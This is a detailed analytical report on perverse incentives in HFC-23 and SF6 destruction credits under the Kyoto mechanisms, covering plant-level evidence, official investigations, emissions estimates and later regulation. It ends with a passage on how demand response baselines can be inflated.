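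Plant 306 is the best documented case. Its ratio cap was 2.88 percent, and its ratio had been higher before it joined the CDM. According to its project document, the plant would burn more HFC-23 than it could receive credits for, and this surplus would be an extra contribution to the environment. EIA points out that the surplus almost disappeared. The plant's ratio was 2.90 percent in 2007 and 2.89 percent each year from 2008 to 2010.

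So plant 306 became slightly less wasteful after it joined. Plant 193, which had recorded the 5.44 percent in 2003, must have improved far more, since its cap could not be above 3 percent. Both operators had a reason to cut waste down to the cap, because waste above it used up fluorine without earning credits. The ratios stopped falling almost exactly at the cap, where further cuts would have reduced the plants' credits, which suggests that the operators could control the ratios and knew the cap.

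These figures do not show how low the ratios would have gone without credits. At plant 232, the ratio had fallen in both 2003 and 2004 before it settled just above the cap. The decline might have continued if the operator had not been paid for the waste, but three annual figures are too few to establish a trend. Carbon Market Watch found that the average ratio across twelve plants with data for both periods was lower in 2008 than in the base years. It warned that the trend was less clear than its graph suggested, because the plants differed so much.

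Some of the bunching may also have come from selective reporting. The Panel told the CDM Executive Board that AM0001 did not prevent an operator from measuring the concentration of HFC-23 several times and choosing the most attractive result. A plant with a falling ratio could then have reported one that stayed at the cap. It would have earned credits for reductions that did not happen, without producing any extra gas.

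The operator of Plant 449 seems to have learned the rule over time. The plant's ratio was below the cap in its first monitoring report and above it in every later one. Carbon Market Watch asked whether the operator had noticed only after the first report how much money it was losing. A change of catalyst or an equipment problem could also have raised the ratio, and the monitoring reports do not record the managers' reasoning. By contrast, the operators of the three plants with variable ratios either had not noticed the incentive or chose not to act on it.

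### What happened when the credits ran out

A plant that reached its production cap before its crediting year ended could earn no more credits until the next year began. For those weeks or months, it had the same equipment and staff but no reward for producing waste HFC-23. If the operator had been keeping the ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 high to earn credits, the operator now had a reason to lower it.

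Plant 1105 could not earn credits from December 2008 to April 2009. Its waste ratio averaged 1.1 percent over those five months, below its lowest base-year ratio of 1.64 percent. The CDM Meth Panel checked the plant's HCFC-22 output and found it in the normal range, so unusually low production does not explain the drop. When the plant could earn credits again, its ratio went back above the cap.

Plant 151 behaved similarly. Carbon Market Watch (2010) reports that its ratio was between 2.71 and 3.04 percent while it was eligible for credits and fell to 1.80 percent when it was not. Credits alone don't fully explain the higher ratio. The plant's lowest base-year ratio was 2.44 percent, and an operator interested only in credits would have run it just above that level, because the extra waste earned nothing. Still, the drop to 1.80 percent shows that the plant could run with much less waste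 than it reported in its credited periods.

Plant 306 is a counterexample. The World Bank identified two periods when the plant claimed no credits, from 26 September to 21 December in both 2007 and 2009. Its ratios in those periods were 2.89 and 2.90 percent, almost the same as when it was earning credits.

| Plant | Lowest base-year ratio | Ratio when it could earn credits | Ratio when it earned none |
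|---|---|---|---|
| 1105 | 1.64% | above 1.64% | 1.1% |
| 151 | 2.44% | 2.71–3.04% | 1.80% |
| 306 | 2.88% | 2.89–2.90% | 2.89–2.90% |

The Bank took the figures for plant 306 as evidence that credits were not driving its waste ratio, which is a reasonable reading. But the operator may simply have seen no point in adjusting the process for three months and then changing it back. This second explanation fits better with a ratio that stayed within 0.02 percentage points of the cap for years, though the data can't rule out the Bank's.

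The drops at plants 1105 and 151 are the best evidence of intent in the CDM records, because the waste fell when the reward for it stopped. They come from only two of the monitoring reports, and either plant could have installed a new catalyst at that time by coincidence. But coincidence is a less plausible explanation for drops at two plants in different countries, and for plant 1105's return to its old ratio as soon as the credits resumed.

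The drops also allow a rough estimate of the share of credits that were false. If plant 1105 would have run at 1.1 percent all the time without the CDM, about a third of its credits were false, because it received credits for waste of up to 1.64 percent. The same calculation for plant 151, with 1.80 and 2.44 percent, gives about a quarter. EIA claims that plant 1105 received around twice as many credits as it would have at the lower ratio. This seems too high, because the cap limited it to about one and a half times as many.

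Lambert Schneider, one of the Öko-Institut researchers who had warned the board in 2004, published the findings in a 2011 journal article, *Perverse incentives under the CDM: an evaluation of HFC-23 destruction projects*. He concluded that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits for destroying it, and inferred that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real". Calel welcomed the article as systematic evidence on a question that suspicion and speculation had dominated until then.

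### Plants that stopped at their production cap

Schneider also concluded that CDM rules were the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the plants made. In mid-2010 the CDM Meth Panel counted twelve plants that stopped producing when they reached their production cap, six that exceeded it and two that stayed below it.

Plant 767, at the Zhonghao Chenguang Research Institute of Chemical Industry in China, followed the crediting calendar most closely. It made a fairly steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it had used up its cap. It then cut production and, in April 2008, shut down completely. It restarted on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year, and Carbon Market Watch found the same restart date each year.

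The operator evidently planned production around the credits, but it did not necessarily make more HCFC-22 over the whole year. The Panel suggested that operators might schedule the maintenance every chemical plant needs for the period after they reached the cap, when a stoppage costs them least. A plant could also build up stock while it was earning credits and sell it during the shutdown.

Output could also have stayed near the cap each year for an innocent reason, because the cap reflected the plant's best base year, which may have been close to the most it could make. The EIA report quotes the World Bank as saying that the plants had "operated closer to their capacity production". EIA objected that the Bank gave no figures for the twelve plants in question, and that a plant that shuts down for a month or more has capacity to spare. The objection is strong for plant 767, but for the other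 eleven its strength depends on how much each could have produced in a full year.

Prices give some support to the view that credits kept plants running. Carbon Market Watch cites a Chinese trade magazine that reported that the price of HCFC-22 fell in 2008 from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne, the lowest on record. Raw material costs had risen, and two factories told the magazine they could not make a profit at that price. A plant that loses money on its refrigerant but still produces up to its cap is probably doing so for the credits. The CDM could itself have lowered the price, since plants with credit income could afford to sell at a loss, but the financial crisis and ordinary overcapacity might also have contributed.

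The Panel found that Chinese plants, inside and outside the CDM, ran at 60 to 70 percent of capacity in 2008. It could not rule out that the older CDM plants would have cut production that year without credits. Plants 306 and 11 ran at over 90 percent of capacity in 2008. But both produced more than their caps allowed them to claim credits for, so credits do not explain their production above the caps.

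Plants 115 and 807 stayed below their output caps, which is evidence against a general scheme to produce refrigerant for its waste. Their operators could have earned more credits by raising output to the cap, but for several years they did not. Plant 807 kept its waste ratio just above the cap on that ratio, so its operator may have known about the incentive but lacked the capacity or the will to produce more. Plant 115 followed the incentive in neither its output nor its waste ratio.

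### The World Bank's defence and the reply

The World Bank had a large stake in the dispute. In 2006 its Umbrella Carbon Facility fund contracted to buy almost 130 million credits from plants 11 and 306 for €775 million. The Bank published a defence in August 2010, while the CDM's board was still investigating. By 25 August the board was reviewing credit requests from six HFC-23 projects, including one for 3.26 million credits from plant 306.

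Szabo's *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants* reports the World Bank's view that the CDM Watch analysis was "narrow and simplistic" and left out operating conditions and technical capacity. The Bank added that Chinese production of HCFC-22 far exceeded the CDM plants' output, and that fast economic growth was driving demand. This is a fair reply to the claim that the CDM had created the HCFC-22 boom, but it does not explain why individual plants' waste ratios stayed so close to their caps.

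The Bank's analysis has the same limitation. It shows that plants 11 and 306 regularly made more HCFC-22 than their caps covered, which is good evidence that they were not stopping production to suit the credits. But Carbon Market Watch had named these two plants because of their waste ratios. The analysis describes the ratios after registration as "consistent" from one monitoring period to the next, though an operator aiming at a target would also be expected to produce consistent ratios.

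The Bank also argued that plants outside the CDM were less efficient, with an average waste ratio of 3.7 percent. Nobody had measured this figure at the plants. Stephen Montzka and other atmospheric scientists had estimated it from concentrations of HFC-23 in the air and from national statistics. They used this calculation:

ratio outside the CDM = (global HFC-23 emissions − emissions of industrialised countries) ÷ (HCFC-22 output of developing countries − output of CDM plants).

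An error in any of the four quantities carries over into the ratio. Montzka told EIA that his team had not tried to verify the ratios at actual plants. Carbon Market Watch repeated the calculation with a different estimate of global emissions, about 10,000 tonnes a year instead of the Montzka team's 13,500, and got 2.86 percent. The method also assumes that CDM plants released no HFC-23. If some of them vented gas that they could not earn credits for, the calculation wrongly attributes it to non-CDM plants.

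Engineering evidence suggests the opposite. Newer plants tend to produce less waste, and swing plants produce more because their design has to suit several products. Plants outside the CDM were mostly newer, and few were likely to be swing plants. Even if the Bank had been right about the 3.7 percent, that would have shown only that other plants produced more waste. Plant 1105 could have produced less than all of them and still have kept its waste high to earn credits.

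The Bank's last main claim was that plants earned less from credits than from HCFC-22. EIA answered with figures for plant 306, which makes 34.7 tonnes of HCFC-22 for each tonne of HFC-23, an HFC-23 to HCFC-22 ratio of 2.88 percent. The second column below applies China's 65 percent tax to EIA's credit figures.

| Income per tonne of HFC-23 | Before the tax on credits | After the tax on credits |
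|---|---|---|
| 11,700 credits at €8 each | €93,600 | €32,760 |
| 11,700 credits at €6 each | €70,200 | €24,570 |
| 34.7 tonnes of HCFC-22 at a record price of €1,626 | €56,422 | €56,422 |
| The same HCFC-22 after paying for raw materials | about €20,800 | about €20,800 |

Before tax, the credits brought in more than the refrigerant, even at the refrigerant's record price. After tax, a Chinese operator received more from refrigerant sales, as the Bank said. But most of that income paid for raw materials, so the credits still contributed more to profit, which is the better guide to how an operator would behave. In India, which had no such tax, the company SRF reported that credits made up 66 percent of its fluorochemical revenue in 2009.

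EIA also overreached when it concluded that half to two thirds of the credits were illegitimate. It compared the CDM caps, which averaged 2.75 percent, with the waste ratios of 1 to 1.4 percent at the best plants in the world. This assumes that every CDM plant would have matched the best plants without credits, which is doubtful because the CDM plants averaged over 3 percent in their base years, when they had little or no credit income to gain from waste. EIA's argument about plant 1105 was stronger because it relied on a waste ratio that the plant itself had achieved.

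### The Panel's findings

The Meth Panel delivered its full report in November 2010, after studying the monitoring reports, sending questions to the operators and hiring consultants. It found the allegations "correct for the specific instance" but not true of all plants, because some did the opposite.

The Panel saw the clearest problem in the plants' waste ratios, which had become stable and rarely dropped below the cap. It concluded that operators at many plants could control these ratios, and it described the income from credits as a strong disincentive to reducing them further. It was more sceptical that plants were making HCFC-22 mainly for its waste, because the caps limited how much production could earn credits and demand for HCFC-22 was well above that amount.

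The board had asked whether the baselines accurately described what would have happened without the CDM. The Panel identified several circumstances in which they would be too high, but it lacked accurate enough information to determine which plants these applied to. It could not rule out that some baselines were too high, and it recommended that the board revise AM0001.

The Panel did not try to judge the operators, which it considered outside its remit. This is defensible for a body that writes calculation methods, because if a plant would have run at 1.1 percent without credits, a baseline of 1.64 percent is too high whether the manager planned it or simply never had a reason to improve. But the most thorough official investigation therefore left the question of intent open. The Panel's phrase about specific instances is also somewhat ambiguous, because the Panel confirmed what Carbon Market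 Watch had seen in the records without endorsing the group's explanation.

### Russian plants under looser oversight

Russia took part in Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for projects in countries that had emission limits. National governments regulated 97 percent of Joint Implementation projects, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*, whereas an international board had to approve every CDM project. A host government had to give up one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued, which would normally give it a reason to check the numbers, but Russia had far more allowances than it needed.

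*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) examined three projects at Russian chemical plants that earned credits for destroying HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). SF6 is also a greenhouse gas, with 16,300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide over 20 years, according to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*. As with HFC-23, a plant could destroy SF6 for less than the credits were worth.

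Crediting began in 2008, but waste production jumped in 2011, when the plants could earn credits by producing more. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* reports that all three projects sharply increased the amounts they destroyed that year. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* identifies the sites as the KCKK Polymer plant in the Kirov region and the HaloPolymer plant in Perm. Waste gas generation rose dramatically at both plants between 2008 and 2013.

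Output of the main products did not rise correspondingly, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). In the CDM's base years, by contrast, HCFC-22 output was also growing. A boom in demand could explain higher output at the Chinese plants, but not why a Russian plant made more waste while making about the same amount of product. Russia also had no ratio cap like the CDM's in force by then, so the operators could earn credits from the additional waste.

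A technical fault is unlikely to explain the rise, because it happened at all three projects in the same year, and particularly because two different gases were involved. But three projects are a small sample, and all were in Russia, so some other change in industry there could have affected them together. Schneider was on the Executive Board of the rival scheme, the CDM, when the study appeared, as disclosed in the article, although he had also been one of the CDM's sharpest critics.

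Schneider told Climate Home News that the plants' conduct amounted to "damaging the climate for profit". Kollmuss was more careful, telling The Daily Star that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Gas production records can show that waste rose when it became profitable, but proving fraud would take evidence of what the managers knew and decided, such as internal instructions to change the process.

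Specialists who knew the Russian projects disagreed about the findings. Some told the newspaper that problems with destroying chemicals for credits were long-standing and well known, and that they had occurred in China for years. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the criticism.

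## Whether the HFC-23 credits raised total emissions, and what followed them

Some HFC-23 plants sold credits for reductions that did not happen. Total emissions could still have stayed level or fallen, because the caps also left some real reductions without credits.

### The 2016 estimate

Munnings and colleagues estimated both amounts for twelve projects, eleven in China and one in Mexico, from 2006 to 2013. They compared each plant's baseline with an estimate of the HFC-23 the plant would have released without the CDM. They assumed actual emissions were zero because the incinerators destroyed nearly all the gas.

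No forecasts existed for individual plants, so the researchers started from each plant's 2002 emissions and applied three growth paths. Archie McCulloch, a specialist in HFC-23 emissions, supplied all three. The low and high paths are his forecasts for developing countries as a whole, and the intermediate path is his suggestion for a single plant.

- In the low scenario, plants install incinerators without being paid to. Emissions rise by a third until 2005 and fall to about half their 2002 level by 2013.
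- In the intermediate scenario, emissions grow by 4.6 percent a year until 2007 and then stay flat, 25 percent above their 2002 level.
- In the high scenario, nobody installs incinerators, and emissions reach 2.8 times their 2002 level by 2013.

They combined these with three baseline cases. The benchmark case projects each plant's 2002 output forward at the expected growth rate, so operators cannot influence it. The "perverse incentives" case, which Munnings and colleagues consider the closest to the real CDM, uses the output and waste ratios that plants recorded in the base years. The "strong" case also assumes that plants 151 and 767 would have made no HFC-23 without credits, because both cut monthly output to less than a quarter of its average after reaching their caps.

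| Case | Growth scenario | Over-credited (tonnes of HFC-23) | Under-credited (tonnes of HFC-23) | Net change in emissions (million tonnes CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Low | 7,411 | 2,928 | +66 |
| Benchmark | Intermediate | 0 | 5,129 | −76 |
| Benchmark | High | 0 | 37,495 | −555 |
| Perverse incentives | Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +118 |
| Perverse incentives | Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | about 0 |
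| Perverse incentives | High | 187 | 34,187 | −503 |
| Strong | Low | 13,596 | 3,650 | +147 |
| Strong | Intermediate | 8,392 | 5,656 | +40 |
| Strong | High | 2,877 | 31,899 | −430 |

In their preferred intermediate-growth case, the two amounts differ by only 15 tonnes. They concluded that the projects probably had little net effect on emissions, and that looking only at over-crediting exaggerates the damage.

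The comparison in tonnes of HFC-23 omits an undercount in the credits that favours the CDM. The last column, like the study, converts each tonne of the gas to 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but each tonne destroyed earned only 11,700 credits, the older Kyoto figure. Allowing for this lowers the result by about 129 million tonnes in all six cases with perverse incentives. The intermediate result in the preferred case becomes a clear reduction, and the worst case falls from 147 million tonnes to under 20 million. The correction depends on the warming figure used. *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (Stanley, Say and colleagues, 2020) uses 12,690, which would reduce the correction to about 41 million tonnes.

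### What the near-zero result depends on

The result depends much more on the growth scenario than on the incentives. In the preferred case, moving from low to high growth changes it by 621 million tonnes, while moving from the benchmark to the strong case at intermediate growth changes it by 116 million. Neither the low nor the high growth scenario is very likely. The low scenario requires plants in developing countries to have installed incinerators outside the CDM, and Munnings and colleagues knew of none that had. The high scenario applies a whole region's growth to existing plants, although new plants accounted for part of that growth.

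The intermediate result is close to zero because large errors at different plants cancel out. Plants 11 and 306 account for two thirds of the over-crediting, and plant 193 for more than half of the under-crediting. Both figures are doubtful:

- The intermediate scenario allows plants 11 and 306 to grow by 25 percent after 2002. Their output actually more than doubled and then stayed above their caps, probably because of demand. If so, most of their over-crediting disappears, unless they would also have cut their waste ratios.
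- The scenario starts from 2002, when plant 193 had a waste ratio of 5.8 percent. The ratio had fallen to 4.06 percent by 2004, before the plant earned any credits. If it would have stayed there, the plant was under-credited by much less.

Correcting the first error would make the CDM look better and correcting the second would make it look worse, so the near-perfect balance is partly luck.

The base-year data also cannot show how much of the over-crediting was deliberate. The preferred case treats any growth beyond the forecast as a response to the credits, even if a booming market caused it. In the intermediate scenario, under-crediting rises from 5,129 tonnes in the benchmark case to 5,941 in the preferred case. Inflating a baseline can only reduce under-crediting, so the difference between the two cases must include something other than inflation.

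In another test, Munnings and colleagues compare the growth of the twelve plants' HFC-23 emissions with McCulloch's forecast for developing countries. The plants' emissions grew by 5.5 percent between 2003 and 2004, less than the forecast 13.5 percent. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the plants did not inflate their baselines, because a plant with a ratio above 3 percent could lower it to 3 percent without lowering its baseline. Its emissions could therefore grow slowly while its output and baseline grew fast.

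The study also leaves out eight projects, counting Ulsan twice because it used two versions of the rules. Two followed the early versions of AM0001, which had no production cap, five had not published the necessary data, and one had too few monitoring reports. Together the eight accounted for about 16 percent of expected HFC-23 emissions. They include all five Indian projects, whose operators did not pay China's 65 percent tax and so had more to gain from extra credits. If every credit from the missing projects were false, over-crediting would rise by roughly 7,900 tonnes, which would turn the intermediate result into an increase but barely affect the high one.

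According to Munnings and colleagues, a simpler 2014 study by Xuekun Fang and colleagues compared the monitoring reports with the credits issued and found that plants had destroyed about 20 percent more HFC-23 than they received credits for. The caps therefore had an effect, but the CDM did not necessarily under-credit by 20 percent, since some of the destroyed gas may have existed only because operators kept their waste ratios high. For this reason, Munnings and colleagues preferred to estimate business as usual separately.

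### Extra and displaced HCFC-22

The 2016 study counts only HFC-23 from the participating plants. If credits led these plants to make more HCFC-22, the effect on total emissions also depends on what the extra output replaced. In its 2014 report *Options for continuing GHG abatement from CDM and JI industrial gas projects*, the Öko-Institut notes that production could move from plants that already burned their waste or had lower waste ratios, or that cheap HCFC-22 could replace less harmful products.

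Suppose a CDM plant with a 3 percent waste ratio makes an extra 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and earns 351,000 credits for burning the waste. At 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of HFC-23, the results are:

| What the extra output replaces | Real reduction (tonnes CO₂ equivalent) | Credits minus real reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 351,000 |
| Output from a plant that burns its waste | 0 | 351,000 |
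| Output from a plant that vents, with a 2% ratio | 234,000 | 117,000 |
| Output from a plant that vents, with a 4% ratio | 468,000 | −117,000 |

According to the Öko-Institut, newer plants in developing countries generally vented their HFC-23, so taking business from them would have prevented some real emissions. Extra HCFC-22 that replaced no other plant's output would have done the most harm, because HCFC-22 is also a greenhouse gas, with 1,810 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. If the extra 1,000 tonnes eventually leaked out of air conditioners, they would add 1.81 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, five times the number of false credits. HCFC-22 that a factory turns into plastic does not add these emissions.

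Atmospheric measurements cannot show how much HFC-23 plants made only to earn credits for destroying it, because that gas was burned before it could reach the air. The destruction was real, however. Stanley and colleagues report that global HFC-23 emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, partly because of the CDM and partly because of cuts in industrialised countries.

### New rules and bans on the credits

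The CDM's board suspended AM0001 in 2010, after the Meth Panel confirmed that the methodology had serious flaws, according to CDM Watch's *HFC-23 saga continues* (2011). But registered projects could keep earning credits. CDM Watch's *The Latest on HFC-23* explains that new rules would apply to a project only when it renewed its crediting period. The plant at Ulsan had applied to renew under the original rules, which would probably have earned it another 10 million credits.

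In May 2011 the Panel proposed to replace each plant's highest historical output with its average, and to lower the ceiling on the waste ratio from 3 percent to either 1 or 1.4 percent. CDM Watch (2011) wanted 0.2 percent. It argued that even at 1 percent, the credits could be worth more than the HCFC-22 cost to make. Whether that is right depends on the price of credits. With a production cost of $1.70 per kilogram, and ignoring tax and incineration costs, the break-even prices are:

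| Waste ratio that earns credits | Credits per kg of HCFC-22 | Credit price that covers the production cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.351 | $4.84 |
| 1.4% | 0.164 | $10.38 |
| 1.2% | 0.140 | $12.11 |
| 1% | 0.117 | $14.53 |
| 0.2% | 0.023 | $72.65 |

The Panel put the market price of HFC-23 credits in late 2011 at about $7. At that price, any of the proposed ratios would have made it unprofitable to produce HCFC-22 just for its waste. CDM Watch was also concerned that even a modest subsidy could help CDM plants take sales from cleaner competitors or delay the phase-out of HCFC-22 under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A lower ratio reduces that subsidy whatever the credit price.

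The CDM Executive Board's *Request to the Meth Panel related to the draft revised methodology AM0001* (2011) sets out a compromise that the board considered in September 2011. The ratio would be 1 percent, or 1.2 percent for operators who also burned HFC-23 from newer production lines that could not earn credits. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* recommended this, provided that the extra gas burned at least matched the extra credits. The Panel estimated that the higher ratio would add at most 4.4 million credits a year, while the newer lines could be releasing up to 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Where an existing incinerator had room for the extra gas, burning it was profitable in every scenario the Panel tried.

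The Panel noticed that its condition could reward waste. In its example, a plant makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on lines that earn credits and 2,000 tonnes on a newer line with a 2 percent waste ratio. Using the higher ratio for the lines that earn credits would bring 702,000 extra credits, but burning the newer line's waste would prevent only 468,000 tonnes of emissions, so the plant would not qualify for that ratio. The operator could make the plant qualify by raising the newer line's waste ratio. The Panel says 2.5 percent would be enough, but by its own figures the ratio would have to reach 3 percent. To prevent this, the Panel proposed a minimum size for the newer lines.

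The board then adopted version 6 of AM0001, which set the baseline ratio at 1 percent. Few plants could run below that, so plants had little reason to keep their waste high. A plant with a production cap of 10,000 tonnes would earn 1.17 million credits a year whether its ratio was 3 percent or 1.5 percent. Under versions 3 to 5, it would have earned 1.755 million fewer credits at the lower ratio. The Öko-Institut expected the CDM projects to receive credits for only about a third of their reductions by 2020. It judged that version 6 had removed the incentive to produce extra waste, but that high credit prices could still give HCFC-22 an advantage over its alternatives.

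By then the main buyers were leaving. New Zealand banned HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading scheme from December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. Munnings and colleagues argue that a ban was probably unfounded if it rested only on the claim that the projects cut emissions by far less than they were credited for. Their estimates support this for the scheme as a whole, though not for every plant. The price was a better reason for the bans, since buyers were paying many times what it cost to destroy the gas.

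### What happened when the payments stopped

By 2014 CDM credits sold for well under €1. Operators earned nothing else from burning HFC-23 and could stop easily. The Öko-Institut estimated that burning it cost existing projects only about €0.08 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, including project management and auditing, but an operator without credits or a legal duty to burn the gas still saved money by venting it. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate by Fang and colleagues that emissions could rise by 112 million tonnes a year if the CDM plants stopped burning HFC-23. In June 2013 the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that operators in China and India were considering doing so.

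Some plants did stop destroying HFC-23 when the credits ended. The destruction reported under the CDM peaked at 9,000 tonnes in 2011 and fell to zero by the end of 2014. Stanley and colleagues estimated that global emissions in 2014 would have been 20,800 tonnes if all the CDM incinerators had shut down, and 11,800 tonnes if they had kept running at their peak level. Measured emissions were 14,500 tonnes. By these figures, about 70 percent of the peak destruction continued without credits, although an error in the estimated production or waste ratios would change that share.

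Governments then began to require plants to destroy HFC-23. China reported preventing 45 percent of its HFC-23 emissions in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 98 percent in 2017, under a programme supported by the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. India allowed plants to vent the gas until 13 October 2016, when it ordered all HCFC-22 producers to burn it.

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol required countries to destroy by-product HFC-23 "to the extent practicable" from January 2020, or from the date they ratified it. Adam, Western and colleagues (2024), in *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, explain that in projects paid for by the Multilateral Fund, this means releasing no more HFC-23 than 0.1 percent of the mass of the main product. Under such a rule, an operator gains nothing from a high baseline but does gain from reporting low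 emissions.

### Reported and measured emissions

Scientists can check the reports by measuring HFC-23 in the air. Five remote stations record its concentration, and a simple atmospheric model is used to calculate the global emissions needed to produce the observed rise. The method works well because HFC-23 lasts about 228 years, so almost everything that plants emit stays in the air. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, found that calculated and expected emissions agreed closely from 1995 to 2014, with an average difference of 700 tonnes a year.

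Reported and measured emissions diverged in 2015, when China began reporting large cuts. By 2017, according to Stanley and colleagues, reports implied global emissions of 2,400 tonnes, while atmospheric measurements showed about 14,900. Measured emissions peaked at around 17,000 tonnes in 2018 and 2019. The latest figures, from the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), put measured emissions at about 14,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, but countries reported only 1,003 tonnes of by-product emissions for 2024. Adding every other known source brings the total to between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes, which leaves a gap of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year that the Panel cannot explain. One year of this gap is about as large as the largest net increase that Munnings and colleagues estimated for the CDM over eight years.

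Measurements at Gosan in South Korea showed that eastern China released 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported about 900 tonnes for the whole country. Montzka and colleagues attribute about 40 percent of the global gap to this difference. The source of most of the rest is unknown, because no stations can measure emissions from India, Russia or large parts of China. India reported zero emissions from 2021 to 2024, and nobody has been able to check this with atmospheric measurements.

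Incomplete destruction is the most obvious explanation. Countries reported that their plants generated 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, and measured emissions equal nearly 60 percent of that amount. Adam and colleagues conclude that destruction has fallen short of what countries report, unless scientists have badly underestimated some other source. Unreported HCFC-22 production could also contribute. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel describes how an operator could report zero emissions in good faith if it checks the main vent four times a year and the gas happens to be going to the incinerator each time. China's new accounting rules for HCFC-22 plants, issued in December 2025, took effect in March 2026, too late to affect these figures.

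Weak checking may be part of the problem. In Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, Megumi Seki of the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol, acknowledges that the amounts countries report as destroyed are "taken at the face value". The CDM was stricter because it credited operators only for gas that they measured and an auditor verified. The Öko-Institut found that CDM plants usually released less than 0.01 percent of their waste gas. Plants in industrialised countries, many of which had incinerators but no comparable payment, released on average about 0.4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2011.

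A fund can also pay for HFC-23 destruction without issuing credits, as the Öko-Institut recommended in 2014 for newer plants. The Multilateral Fund did this at the former CDM plant 151, Quimobásicos in Mexico, and required independent verification. Mexico has one such facility, and its reported emissions fell from 128.5 tonnes in 2021 to less than a kilogram in 2024.

### Whether the credits discouraged regulation

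A law requiring HFC-23 destruction would have ended the credits and cost a country's own companies their income from them. In China, the government would also have lost its 65 percent tax on that income. The eleven Chinese projects in the 2016 study expected to earn 65.7 million credits a year, which at $10 each would have brought in about $427 million a year in tax.

The timing fits this explanation. Munnings and colleagues found no law requiring destruction in China or Mexico between 2006 and 2013. China's programme started in 2015, just after the last credited destruction, and India's order came almost three years after its CDM projects ended.

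But governments had other reasons not to act. Plants in developing countries had vented HFC-23 before the CDM existed, and destroying it brings no local benefit such as cleaner air. In late 2013, when credits had lost most of their value, Mexico had no plans to control its plant's emissions. Newer plants are a better test because they could not earn credits, so a law covering only them would not have reduced credit income. Governments did not require those plants to destroy HFC-23 either. This test is still imperfect, because countries were negotiating in 2011 over whether to admit new plants to the CDM, and a law could have forfeited future credits.

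The credits probably delayed regulation in China, where the government had the most to lose, but the evidence is circumstantial. There is no record of a government rejecting a destruction law to protect its credits. Whether the credits delayed regulation could considerably change the estimate of net emissions. If China would otherwise have required destruction from 2010, all of its plants' credits for the next four years, about 260 million, were false. That is more than the over-crediting in any of the nine cases that Munnings and colleagues modelled.

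## Electricity customers paid to use less than usual

An electricity customer's baseline usually comes from the last week or two of meter readings. By then the customer is already in the programme, knows the formula, and can use more electricity to raise its baseline whenever it expects that to be profitable. The caps for most HFC-23 plants, by contrast, came from records that ended in 2004, before the plants had joined the CDM.

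### How a grid operator measures a reduction

A demand response event is a period, typically one to several hours long, when the grid operator asks customers to use less. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) measures the response with a baseline called 10-in-10. Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, describe it in two steps. CAISO first averages the customer's use over ten recent similar days without an event. It then adjusts that average for conditions on the day of the event, by comparing the customer's use in the couple of hours beforehand with its use at the same time on the ten earlier days. The payment is

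payment = *p* × (*a* × *A* − *m*),

where *p* is the reward per kilowatt-hour, *A* is the ten-day average for the hours of the event, *a* is the adjustment and *m* is the metered use during the event. CAISO caps the adjustment at 20 percent in either direction, so *a* is always between 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a household used 5 kWh in the relevant hour on each of the ten days and cuts this to 3 kWh during an event. Without an adjustment, it earns the reward on 2 kWh. If the day is hot and the household used 10 percent more than average in the hours before the event, the adjustment raises its baseline to 5.5 kWh and it earns the reward on 2.5 kWh.

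CAISO leaves event days out of the baseline average because a customer that used less electricity during one event would otherwise have a lower baseline for the next.

### What it costs to raise the average

If the household uses 1 kWh more in that hour on each of the ten days, at a retail price of $0.15 per kWh, it spends $1.50 and raises its baseline by 1 kWh. With a reward of $1.25 per kWh, it earns an extra $1.25 from one event and ends up $0.25 worse off. If two events are measured against the same ten days, it earns an extra $2.50 and ends up $1.00 better off.

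This assumes that the household gets no value from the extra electricity. If it runs the air conditioning harder and values the cooling at 10 cents per kWh, the net cost of the ten days is only $0.50, and a single event is enough to recover it.

The household also must decide before it knows which days will have events. If it uses an extra 1 kWh on every ordinary day, it pays $0.15 for each of those days and earns $1.25 on each event day. It makes money only if more than 10.7 percent of days, or about one in nine, have events. Muthirayan and colleagues derive the same threshold, the retail price divided by the sum of the retail price and the reward, for a scheme in which customers report their own baselines.

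Events are usually rarer than that. With ten events spread over 250 working days, the household would spend $36 to earn $12.50. But operators call events when demand is high, which makes them easier to predict. If all ten fell within 60 working days in summer, the household could start inflating its baseline ten days before the season and spend about $9 to earn the same $12.50.

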